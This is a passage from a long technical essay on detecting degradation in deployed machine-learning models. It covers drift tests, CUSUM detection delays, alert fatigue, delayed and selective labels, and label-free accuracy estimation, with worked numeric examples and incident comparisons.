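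The badly specified query and the 200-feature limit were both in place before November 18, just as the first flu model had always depended partly on winter. Monitoring performance cannot reveal a fault that has not yet affected it, but testing sometimes can. Google could have tried its model on a simulated summer outbreak, and Cloudflare could have tested its software with an oversized file before the database produced one.

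### Which failures get a public report

Published incidents are a biased sample of failures. In a conference talk on how organizations remember their mistakes, Gast (2025) observes that most failures "just fade away" and only a few become stories. A team that notices a decline and retrains the model in time to avoid a failure has no postmortem to write, so published incidents tend to leave out cases where slow decline gave warning.

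Postmortems can greatly understate how often gradual decline precedes abrupt failure, because they leave out the failures that operators prevented. Suppose that a gradual decline precedes 90% of abrupt failures and that operators prevent 90% of the failures they are warned about. Of 100 developing failures, 90 come with a warning, and operators prevent 81 of those. Nine of the 19 remaining failures had a warning, so someone who read only the postmortems would estimate that a decline precedes 47% of failures instead of 90%.

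Hindsight creates the opposite error. An investigator who knows that a model failed will search its earlier charts for signs of trouble. Suppose there are 50 independent charts, each with a 5% chance of showing an apparent decline in any given month. The chance that at least one does so in the month before a failure is 92%, even if declines and failures are unrelated.

Estimates from postmortems could therefore put coverage at 47% when it is actually 90%, or at 92% when declines have no predictive value. Collecting more postmortems of the same kind would not correct these errors.

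An incident report may also mention no warning because nobody was measuring the model's performance. Murphy and Underwood's *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* cites a 2024 survey in which half of practitioners said they did not monitor their models' performance in production. When one of those models fails, there may be no record to check for an earlier decline.

The people who write about an incident also have a stake in how predictable it seems. A company looks better if nobody could have foreseen the failure, while shareholders who sue it have a stronger case if the signs were obvious. Zillow and the shareholders who sued it have both given accounts of the Zillow Offers failure, but neither side's account includes the forecast errors that would show whether there were warning signs.

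Google's flu estimates and the CDC's figures were both public at the time, so anyone can check what was visible in September 2012 without relying on an investigator's memory. The overestimates also lasted too long to be a pattern someone found by searching through many charts. Cloudflare's flat error rate alone would prove little, because another chart might have shown a precursor. The explanation of the cause is more convincing. The permission change created the faulty file, so there was no faulty file to detect before 11:05.

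Papasian and Underwood's review is less affected by the first bias than a collection of famous incidents, because it covers one pipeline's outages whether or not the public heard of them. It still leaves out failures that someone prevented.

These cases show that some abrupt failures have no measurable precursor and that operators can overlook a precursor for months, but they don't show how common either situation is. The table below compares the incidents, with "lead time" measured from the first sign that a monitor could reasonably have caught.

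| Incident | What changed | First measurable sign | When someone noticed | When the damage came | Usable lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends, 2009 | A new flu virus spread in spring | Week ending May 2, 2009 | Soon after the virus spread | From the same week | None |
| Google Flu Trends, 2013 | Probably both search features and news coverage | March 2012 for the start of the season, September 2012 at the latest for constant overestimates | Late January 2013, by an outsider | January 2013 | Four to ten months, which Google did not use |
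| Zillow Offers, 2021 | House prices and, allegedly, managers' additions to offers | Not public | By October 2021, when buying stopped | Third quarter of 2021 | Unknown |
| Models in the COVID-19 pandemic, as Rootly describes them | The data reaching the models | None on the dashboards | After the models had failed | Not dated | None reported |
| Cloudflare, November 18, 2025 | Database permissions, at 11:05 | The first oversized file, after 11:05 | 11:31, by an automated test | From 11:20 or 11:28 | At most 23 minutes, too short for a three-hour repair |

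## Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

Google's flu estimates ran too high for most of a year before January 2013, and a simple count would have exposed the problem. Most declines are fainter and happen among many harmless changes, such as customers buying more toys in December or a hospital installing a new scanner. A useful monitor detects these declines without raising an alarm at every change, because people soon ignore a monitor that reacts to everything.

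### How a monitor reaches a decision

Most drift monitors use a two-sample test, which compares a window of recent cases with a reference window from a period when the model worked well. The test reduces the difference between the windows to one number, the test statistic, and the monitor raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. Designers often set the threshold so that, when nothing has changed, the statistic would exceed it by chance in 5% of comparisons.

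Drift monitors often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For payment amounts in the fraud model, this is the largest gap, at any amount, between the share of payments below that amount in the reference window and the share in the recent window. Suppose 60% of reference payments were under $50, 52% of recent ones are, and the gap is smaller at every other amount. The statistic is then 0.08. With 1,000 payments in each window, the threshold at the 5% significance level is about 0.061, so the monitor raises an alarm. With 200 in each, the threshold is 0.136 and there is no alarm. With a million in each, the threshold is about 0.002, so a shift of a fifth of a percentage point is enough to raise an alarm.

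More data therefore lets the test detect smaller changes, whether or not they matter. Nothing in the calculation involves the model's accuracy.

A model with many inputs needs many such tests. If each of the 1,000 or more inputs to Stripe's Radar had its own test at the 5% level, about 50 would raise an alarm by chance each time the tests were run. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 1,000 tests on windows of 1,000 payments, this raises the threshold from 0.061 to 0.103, which is too high to detect the eight-point shift.

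Repeating a test over time also raises the chance of a false alarm. Thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of producing at least one. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a test designed to give false alarms 10% of the time. It met that target when they ran it once on a fixed-size sample, but when they reran it as new data arrived, the share of simulations with a false alarm quickly rose above 10%.

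### Changed data without lost accuracy, and the reverse

Podkopaev and Ramdas also show that a large drift can be harmless. In one example, a model sorts points into two classes, each clustered around a centre. The centres are four standard deviations apart, so the clusters hardly overlap. The share of points in one class then falls from 70% to 30%, which any test on the inputs would detect with a modest sample. Under these assumptions, the best model for the old mix falls only from 97.9% to 97.0% accuracy.

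If the centres of the two classes are two standard deviations apart, the direction of the drift determines whether accuracy rises or falls. Suppose one class makes up 25% of cases when the model is built, and the model is about 87% accurate. Accuracy falls to 74% if that class grows to 75% of cases, but rises to 91% if it shrinks to 10%. With enough data, a test on the inputs would raise an alarm in both cases.

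Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same, as in pure concept drift. A test on the inputs then raises an alarm only by chance. Naveed and colleagues found that only two of 94 sources monitored concept drift itself, whereas drift in inputs and in predictions was among the most common monitoring targets. Many sources do track accuracy, which shows the drop once labels are available.

### How much data a drift test needs

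In *Failing Loudly*, an influential early comparison of drift tests, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of objects and animals. They added noise to some of the test images, rotated or shifted them, or removed examples of one class. Then they measured how often each drift test detected the change, using samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

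The best method overall compared the image classifier's own class probabilities before and after the change, using one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test per class with a Bonferroni correction. The table gives the share of tests in which this method detected a change.

| Size of change | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
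| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

The tests needed 10,000 images to detect small changes as often as they detected large ones with 20. But "small" and "large" describe how much the images changed, and some of the detected changes did no harm. In one experiment, a classifier trained on photographs of objects from one side was tested on photographs from the other side. The test correctly detected a change, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The method even raised an alarm on the original, unaltered digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, a real difference with no practical importance.

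Rabanser and colleagues proposed a way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. A second model picks out the new cases that look least like the old data, a person labels them, and the operator checks how many the original model got right. The check needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of all cases. Someone must still supply correct labels promptly, which is easy for handwritten digits but hard for fraud.

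### Counting errors with CUSUM

An operator who has labels can test for errors directly. The standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running score. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the rule. After each case, the monitor divides the probability of the latest result if the model has got worse by its probability if the model hasn't, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. The monitor resets the score to zero if it falls below zero and raises an alarm if it reaches a threshold.

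Suppose a healthy model is right 90% of the time, and the operator wants to know if accuracy falls to 87%. Each error adds ln(0.13/0.10), or 0.262, to the score, and each correct prediction subtracts 0.034. While accuracy stays at 90%, the score loses about 0.004 per case on average and keeps returning to zero. If accuracy falls to 87%, the score gains about 0.005 per case on average.

The average number of cases needed to detect a sudden change is approximately

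detection delay ≈ ln(γ) / KL,

where γ is the average number of cases between false alarms and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new error rate p lies from the old error rate q:

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), no procedure can achieve a shorter delay than this as γ becomes very large. Better software cannot remove the limit, because each case provides little information about a small change.

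With γ = 100,000, ln(γ) is about 11.5. The last column of the table assumes that 100 labelled cases arrive each day.

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | KL | Labelled cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.0046 | about 2,500 | 25 days |
| 80% | 0.044 | about 260 | under 3 days |
| 60% | 0.31 | about 37 | 9 hours |

The fall to 60% is ten times as large as the fall to 87%, but detecting it takes only about 1/67 as many cases. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so a decline half as large takes about four times as many cases to detect. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also notes that the detection delay is large for faint changes.

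The formula somewhat overestimates the detection delay. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that a threshold of ln(γ) guarantees at least γ cases between false alarms, and in practice there are often more. A finer approximation suggests that if the operator lowered the threshold until false alarms came 100,000 cases apart on average, detecting the fall to 87% would still take roughly 1,100 cases, compared with about 30 for the fall to 60%.

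This is a problem for anyone who relies on slow decline as a warning, because the decline is much harder to detect than the failure. Suppose accuracy drops to 87% and then, 20 days later, collapses to 60%. By then the monitor has seen 2,000 labelled cases, and its score has climbed on average to about 9.2, short of the alarm threshold of 11.5. The alarm comes about 27 cases after the collapse, compared with about 136 if there had been no earlier decline.

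A decline in many small steps takes even longer to detect. If accuracy falls from 90% by 0.1 points a day, the score doesn't start climbing steadily until two weeks later, when accuracy drops below about 88.6%. The alarm sounds after about six weeks, when accuracy is near 86%. That is ample warning of a failure three months into the decline, but too late for one that happens after a week.

Dividing the data makes declines take longer to detect. A country that supplies 2% of the cases produces two labelled cases a day, so a fall from 90% to 87% on its payments would take more than three years to detect. Even a collapse to 60% would take over two weeks.

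For a company with millions of labelled cases a day, the delay is trivial. Such a company can also reduce false alarms with little added delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ. Making chance alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay by only 20%. But γ covers only alarms caused by random noise, not alarms about real but harmless changes, which become more frequent as the data grows.

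### Drift alarms in chest X-rays

The COVID-19 pandemic created a natural experiment by suddenly changing which patients hospitals X-rayed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario, taken before and after the virus arrived. A neural network checked each image for 14 conditions. The researchers tracked the network's AUROC alongside a drift test that combined features of the images with the network's outputs.

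The drift test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, but the model's AUROC barely changed. The alarm was therefore a false warning of lost accuracy, although a hospital would still want to know that its patients had changed. Kore and colleagues recommend using such alarms to decide when to re-evaluate a model, which is less drastic than retraining it or switching it off.

The steady AUROC is an average over all 14 conditions, so it could stay steady even if performance on some of them got worse. When the researchers artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some conditions changed more.

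They also changed the mix of patients in other ways, and the results were hard to predict. With 4,000 X-rays in each window, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it took a 30% increase in patients over 65 for the test to detect the change. It detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 X-rays but missed it with 500, and a small provider might need months to take 4,000.

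Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, measured more directly how often a drift alarm coincides with harm. They tested two public chest X-ray classifiers on images altered in ten ways, such as blurring, brightening or rotation, at three levels of severity, which gave 30 combinations and 60 tests. They measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient has the condition, 0 otherwise).

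Each classifier converts an image into 1,024 numbers, called a representation, and a final layer turns these into a score for each condition. One monitor tracked a summary of the representation, and the other tracked five of the scores. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the score monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each gave a false alarm in only one or two of every 30 comparisons, so noise cannot explain the difference.

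Badea and colleagues tested the monitors on six changes designed to be harmless. The final layer computes the scores as Wh + b, where h is the representation and W and b are fixed. Because h has far more dimensions than there are scores, there are nonzero vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding one to h changes the representation but none of the scores. The representation monitor raised an alarm for all six changes, and the score monitor for none.

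Ordinary image changes were mostly of this harmless kind. In a typical condition, about 87% of the change in the representation, measured by squared size, lay in directions that could not affect the five scores. A monitor that tracks the representation will therefore often react to changes that have no effect on the classifier's output.

Monitoring the scores helps predict some kinds of harm but not others. The shift in average predicted probability best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average harm from other kinds of alteration. For predicting a loss of AUROC, the same shift did worse than guessing, and a statistic based on the representation did best. An operator therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a monitor.

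These results call for caution because the classifiers had AUROCs of only 0.73 and 0.71 on these images, below the standard the researchers had set in advance, and the alterations were artificial. However, two stronger models gave the same result for the six kinds of harmless change. The study also compared fixed batches of images, so it cannot show how quickly a monitor would respond in live use.

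### When most alarms are false

In the invented table of 1,000 model-months, a failure followed 12 of the 212 detected declines. An engineer who investigated all of them would find about 17 harmless declines for every one that preceded a failure. There is a 31% chance that the first 20 would all be harmless. Stopping at that point would be a reasonable judgment from experience, but the next decline could still precede a failure, and it would look like the others.

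Engineers call this alert fatigue. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 sources, including interview and survey studies of practitioners, report trouble with thresholds and alert quality, which the review says wears down engineers' attention. These reports are evidence that teams recognize the problem, but they don't show how many true alarms teams have missed because of it. Measuring that would require a record of ignored alarms and what happened afterward.

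False alarms take more work to dismiss when their causes are hard to find. The most common complaint in the review, from 31 sources, is that it is hard to find which part of a system caused a problem. A drift alarm on one input might come from a holiday, a new customer or another team's broken program, and someone has to check each possibility. Eighteen sources offer methods for detecting drift, but Naveed and colleagues still list distinguishing drift from seasonal variation and noise as an open problem.

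Operators also have little evidence to help them choose a better monitor. Of the 78 sources in the review, nine evaluated an approach or tool in live use, 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and 45, mostly vendors' websites, gave no formal evaluation. Published evaluations mostly measure detection accuracy and speed, and rarely the effects on the business or the people who received the alarms. Buyers need to know how many alarms a product's users received and how many were useful, not just a vendor's count of the teams using it.

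### Alarms only for changes that matter

Defenders of monitoring can fairly reply that operators are free to ignore changes too small to matter. JD.com does this with its rule of retraining after a 5% drop. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, points out that with enough data a monitor could detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.9%, though few operators would retrain a model for that. Heinrichs's method fits a smooth curve to the measurements and raises an alarm only if the curve leaves a tolerated band by more than noise can explain. It checks for improvements as well as declines, because an unexplained improvement may also be a sign of trouble.

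Podkopaev and Ramdas apply the same idea to the error rate. Their monitor raises an alarm when

L > U + ε,

where L is a cautious low estimate of the current error rate, U is a cautious high estimate of the original one and ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. They calculate L so that it remains valid however often the monitor checks it. The chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore stays below a limit chosen in advance, even if the monitor runs for years.

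They tested it by feeding distorted images of digits to a network trained on clean ones, with a tolerance of 10%. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently trigger an alarm. Moving and distorting them slightly did, and this change damaged accuracy most, although a person would hardly notice it. In a second experiment, which added fog to photographs, only the thickest of three levels was consistently harmful enough to raise an alarm. A test for any change at all might well have reacted to all of these distortions.

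The guarantee makes the monitor slower. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled cases from before release, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. An operator who starts from a 10% error rate and tolerates five more points would get an alarm only when L passed 17.5%. When the data keep changing, the method also tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a late failure raises it slowly. If a model is right 90% of the time for 10,000 cases and then falls to 60%, another 2,000 cases must pass before its average error has risen by five points. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does.

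Tolerating any decline also shortens the warning. Suppose again that accuracy falls from 90% by 0.1 points a day, with 100 labelled cases a day, and that the lowest acceptable accuracy is 80%. The CUSUM monitor described above raises an alarm after about six weeks, which leaves roughly eight weeks to respond. If the operator tolerates a five-point fall and sets CUSUM to distinguish 85% accuracy from 80%, the alarm comes at about day 100, just as accuracy reaches 80%. If a sudden collapse follows a decline of only three points, a monitor with a five-point tolerance should raise no alarm before the collapse.

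A tolerance therefore suits an operator who wants to know when a model has become bad enough to fix. An operator who hopes to foresee a collapse has to investigate smaller declines, most of which may not be followed by one. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method also needs true outcomes for at least some predictions, but these can arrive late or in batches.

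## Warnings delayed by late labels

With 100 labelled cases a day, a CUSUM monitor takes about 25 days to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%. Those 25 days start only when labels for the less accurate predictions begin to arrive, which for a lender may be months after the model made the predictions.

### Why labels come late

Some outcomes have not happened yet when the model makes its prediction. A borrower may default months after the lender approves the loan, as Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. The hospital model monitored in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, so a correct prediction of survival takes 14 days to confirm. In Kopanitsa's four hospital systems, labels took between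 a day and eight weeks to arrive.

Other outcomes have already happened but take time to discover. A card payment is fraudulent or genuine from the moment it is made, but the bank may not find out which until the cardholder notices. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a working fraud-detection system, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Confirmation takes weeks if it depends on a chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it.

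Some frauds are never discovered. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that a bank has too few investigators to check every alert, and that some customers rarely read their statements. The quickest labels therefore come mostly from payments the model had already flagged.

In advertising, the label is whether someone who clicked on an ad went on to buy the product, which advertisers call a conversion. The delay between click and purchase ranges from a few milliseconds to months, according to *Display advertising* (2017). No event shows that a customer has decided not to buy, so recent clicks that will lead to a purchase are recorded as negatives, as Yasui and Fujita (2020) describe in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR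 prediction* (2019) notes that without a time limit, no negative label is ever final. An advertiser can count only purchases made within 30 days of the click, but then it must wait 30 days to confirm each negative label.

### Outcomes that the model prevents or changes

Some labels never arrive because the model's decision prevented the outcome. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a bank, which never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The paper cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a lending algorithm's accuracy for all applicants. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar cases in medical testing, hiring, policing and content moderation.

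*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that never exist. A blocked payment was either fraudulent or genuine, and an investigator can phone the cardholder to ask which. A refused loan has no repayment record, so the lender can learn about such applicants only by lending to some of them.

Suppose a fraud model blocks 80 of 100 frauds, and investigators check a random 10% of the payments it blocks. They confirm about eight of the 80, while complaints eventually reveal all 20 missed frauds. The model then appears to catch eight of 28 frauds, or 29%. Counting each checked payment ten times, a method called inverse-propensity weighting, corrects the figure to 80 of 100. Prati and de Faria simulated such a checking policy on real card payments. Their estimate of the share of frauds caught was about 43 percentage points too low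 without the weights and off by half a point with them.

Selective labels can also hide an abrupt failure. If a pipeline fault made a lender's model refuse nine in ten of the applicants who would have repaid, the refused applicants would produce no labels. The default rate among the few it still accepted might not change. Counting refusals would reveal the fault the same day.

Some methods partly make up for the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one loan officer might have accepted an applicant whom another refused. This does not work where a single model decides every case. Lenders also use "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes by reweighting or extrapolating from accepted applicants. The accuracy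 of the result depends on how closely refused applicants resemble accepted ones.

Using a model can distort labels as well as remove them. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients a sepsis model flags would develop sepsis without treatment, and the flags prompt doctors to treat them early, which prevents half of those cases. The records would then show only 20% of the flags as correct. If staff got better at responding over time, that figure would fall further, and the model would appear to degrade gradually even though it was predicting as well as before. Conversely, if a bank records every payment its model blocks as fraud, the model's flags will look 100% correct no matter how inaccurate they become.

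### A 90-day requirement

Suppose labels take 60 days, detection takes another 25 and a response takes five. A decline gives usable warning only if it begins at least

60 + 25 + 5 = 90 days

before the failure.

| Decline begins | Alarm goes off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days before the failure | 35 days before | 30 days to spare |
| 90 days before | 5 days before | Just in time |
| 60 days before | 25 days after | Too late |
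| 30 days before | 55 days after | Too late |

A better statistical test could shorten the 25 days but not the 60 days. Even if detection and response were instant, a decline that began less than 60 days before the failure would give no usable warning.

The failure itself is also slow to appear in the labels. If accuracy collapses to 60%, CUSUM needs only about nine hours' worth of labels to detect it, but the first of those labels arrives 60 days after the collapse. In the last two rows of the table, the alarm about the decline would therefore still be the first sign of a problem in the labels. Retraining has the same delay, because the newest labelled examples are two months old.

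### When the first labels are unrepresentative

Labels arrive at different speeds, and an operator may rely on the early ones. Suppose half arrive after five days and half after 60. The early half supplies 50 labels a day, so it takes 50 days to collect the roughly 2,500 that CUSUM requires. If the decline affects both halves equally, the alarm goes off on day 55, and the required notice falls from 90 days to 60.

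Suppose instead that the whole decline occurs in the cases with slow labels, whose accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. For the first 60 days, every label that arrives from the period of decline comes from the fast half, so the operator's chart stays at 90%. The slow labels from that period then start to arrive and lower the overall figure to 87%, and detection takes another 25 days. The requirement is again 90 days.

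Early labels can make a collapse look acceptable. Suppose a fraud model's catch rate falls overnight from 80% to 50%, below the bank's minimum of 70%. Suppose also that the bank confirms blocked frauds at once, but only 30% of missed frauds are discovered within a day. For one-day-old payments, the measured catch rate falls from 93% to 77%, which is still above the minimum. The bank could avoid this mistake by comparing one-day-old figures only with earlier one-day-old figures, which would make the drop obvious.

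Prati and de Faria simulated labels that took 60 time steps to arrive for positive cases and five for negative ones. In one run, the model appeared to find 86% of the positives when it actually found 71%. They attribute the gap to the surplus of quickly confirmed cases, but in 200 runs of a related simulation with similar delays, the average error in this estimate was close to zero. The second result is easier to explain, because the share of positives found depends only on positive cases, so a long wait makes it out of date without necessarily biasing it. Accuracy and the share of correct flags mix the two classes, so unequal delays can bias them.

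### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

An operator who cannot wait for labels can try to estimate accuracy from the model's current probabilities. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) describes one method. Suppose a fraud model gives four payments risks of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and flags those above 0.5. If the probabilities are calibrated, the two flagged payments should include 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 frauds on average, and the other two should include 0.3 frauds and so 1.7 legitimate payments. The expected number of correct decisions is 1.5 + 1.7 = 3.2 out of four, so the estimated accuracy is 80%. The estimated share of correct flags is 1.5 out of two, or 75%.

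The method assumes that the probabilities are still calibrated on the new data. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so operators usually correct the probabilities first. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy on labelled data. Another method, difference of confidences, starts from the known accuracy and subtracts any drop in average confidence. If a model was 90% accurate and its average confidence has since fallen from 94% to 91%, its estimated accuracy is now 87%.

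Calibration can fail even when only the mix of inputs changes, because a model may be overconfident about one kind of case and underconfident about another. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, address this by giving more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones and recalibrating on the weighted data. They prove that the error in estimated accuracy cannot exceed the remaining calibration error, apart from sampling noise, though the proof does not cover F1. On 959 combinations of model and US census data, the method estimated accuracy, AUROC and F1 better than the alternatives they tested.

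Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that plain average confidence often beat more elaborate methods on synthetic data, and that the ranking of methods depended heavily on the case.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose a different use of confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Let s be a score of the model's confidence in a prediction. On old labelled data, they choose a threshold t so that

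share of cases with s < t = share of wrong predictions.

The estimated error on new data is then the share of new cases with s < t. For example, if a model is 90% accurate on old data, t is the score that 10% of cases fall below. If 16% of new cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 84%. Individual scores don't have to be true probabilities, but the threshold has to separate the same proportion of errors on new data as on old.

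The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and real accuracy after temperature scaling. The two-model column uses the models' disagreement rate as the estimated error rate.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement between two models | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs of the same categories | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
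| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Altered or newly collected photographs, same kinds of object as in training | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| The same, but with kinds of object absent from training | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence had the smallest error in every row, but its error averaged 18 points when new kinds of object appeared. *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* offers a partial fix by flagging cases too far from the training data for the model's confidence to be trusted.

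*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy estimates for image classifiers under 197 kinds of shift, including skin photographs from other institutions. The average error was 7.3 points for temperature scaling, 10.4 for difference of confidences and 4.4 for average thresholded confidence. The paper's own method, which calibrates each class separately and averages several estimates, reduced the error to 3.1 points.

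That is about the size of the decline from 90% to 87% that the operator hopes to detect. The error depends on how the data have shifted, so it may change just when accuracy does. It would then not cancel, as a constant error would, when the operator compares this week's estimate with last week's. Estimates of the measures that fraud teams use were much worse. Even the combined method was off by 14.8 points for F1 and 24.1 for precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct.

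### Why concept drift defeats these estimates

All of these methods calculate their estimate from the inputs and the model's outputs. Under pure concept drift, P(Y|X) changes but the inputs do not. A frozen model then produces the same outputs as before, so the estimate cannot change.

Suppose a fraud model gives each of 1,000 small grocery payments a 2% risk and approves them all. If it is calibrated, it is right about 980 times, and its average confidence correctly estimates its accuracy at 98%. Fraudsters then switch to small grocery orders that look like everyone else's, and 20% of such payments become fraudulent. The model still gives each one a 2% risk, so the estimate stays at 98% while accuracy falls to 80%. Thresholded confidence fails too, because the same share of payments falls below the threshold as before.

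Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the classifier, accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together fix P(Y|X). They also show that the same change in inputs can imply two different accuracies. For example, suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and 90% of those patients cough, as do 10% of the others. A model that diagnoses the disease in everyone who coughs is 90% accurate. The share of patients who cough then rises from 26% to 50%.

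If an epidemic caused the rise, half of the patients now have the disease and the model is still 90% accurate. If local doctors referred more patients who cough, and a coughing patient is as likely to have the disease as before, accuracy falls to 83%. The model's inputs and outputs are identical in both cases, so the operator cannot work out from them which figure is right. Someone has to know why more patients are coughing, or test some of them for the disease.

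According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume that P(Y|X) stays the same. This assumption is reasonable for a hospital that has replaced its scanner, but much less so for a bank whose opponents are trying to change P(Y|X). Li and colleagues designed their method mainly for changes in how images are taken, and they recommend checking it against a small labelled sample if the shift is more severe.

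### Agreement between models

Operators can also compare the predictions of several models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, trained many neural networks on the same task and plotted each one's accuracy on old data against its accuracy on new data. The points often lay close to a straight line after a standard transformation:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b,

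where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Finding a and b this way requires labels for the new data. But when Baek and colleagues plotted how often pairs of networks agreed with each other, which requires no labels, they got nearly the same line.

For photographs with added fog, the agreement line had a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network that was 95% accurate on clear photographs would therefore be about 88% accurate in fog. The line fitted to the true labels gives 87%.

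The method assumes that accuracy follows such a line, and the average error was at most two points on datasets where it did. An operator can check this without labels, because when accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either. Neither followed a line on images of cancer tissue from different hospitals or on photographs from wildlife cameras. The two lines matched only for neural networks, not for random forests or linear models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) has since adapted the method to large pretrained models.

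Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement to raise an alarm rather than to estimate accuracy. Their monitor, D3M, generates many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and records how often each version disagrees with the model. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate exceeds nearly all of those seen on normal data. With 50 unlabelled cases, it detected a known harmful change 99% of the time in cancer-tissue images, 74% in everyday photographs and 69% in heart-disease records. The heart-disease figure varied widely across ten runs (standard deviation 33 points).

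Neither approach can detect pure concept drift, because frozen models then agree exactly as often as they did before.

### Small samples that people label quickly

Labels for data from after the change can reveal concept drift, although *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that they are costly and slow to obtain. A team can reduce the cost by having people label a small random sample within a day or so. This works when a person can already tell the right answer, as a radiologist can by rereading an X-ray, but not when the answer is still unknown, such as whether a new borrower will default next year.

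Random selection matters because it doesn't depend on the case or the model's decision, so the sample represents all the traffic. If real accuracy is 90%, an estimate from 100 random cases will be within about six points of it 95% of the time, and an estimate from 400 will be within three. About 60 random labels would match the average error of 3.1 points that Li and colleagues achieved without any.

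A random sample can easily miss rare outcomes. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no fraud. The team can instead check more of the payments that the model flags and weight the results, as in the earlier example. In short simulations by Prati and de Faria, weighted estimates of the share of positives found were nearly right on average but varied widely. With the wrong selection probabilities, the estimate was 23 points too high. Filling in the missing labels with the model's calibrated probabilities gave steadier estimates, but on the card payments, the estimated share of frauds caught was 14 points too low once labels were also late.

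Quick labels that arrive after one day shorten the 90-day requirement only if the team gets at least about 30 of them a day. With 100 a day, collecting 2,500 takes 25 days, and the requirement falls to 1 + 25 + 5 = 31 days. With 20 a day, collecting them takes 125 days and the requirement rises to 131, so the team would do better to wait for the ordinary labels.

A collapse to 60% takes only about 37 labels to detect, and even 20 labels a day would reveal it in about three days instead of 60 days. A small daily sample can therefore quickly show that a model has failed, but it is poorly suited to detecting the faint decline that might have come first.

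### Tests in live use

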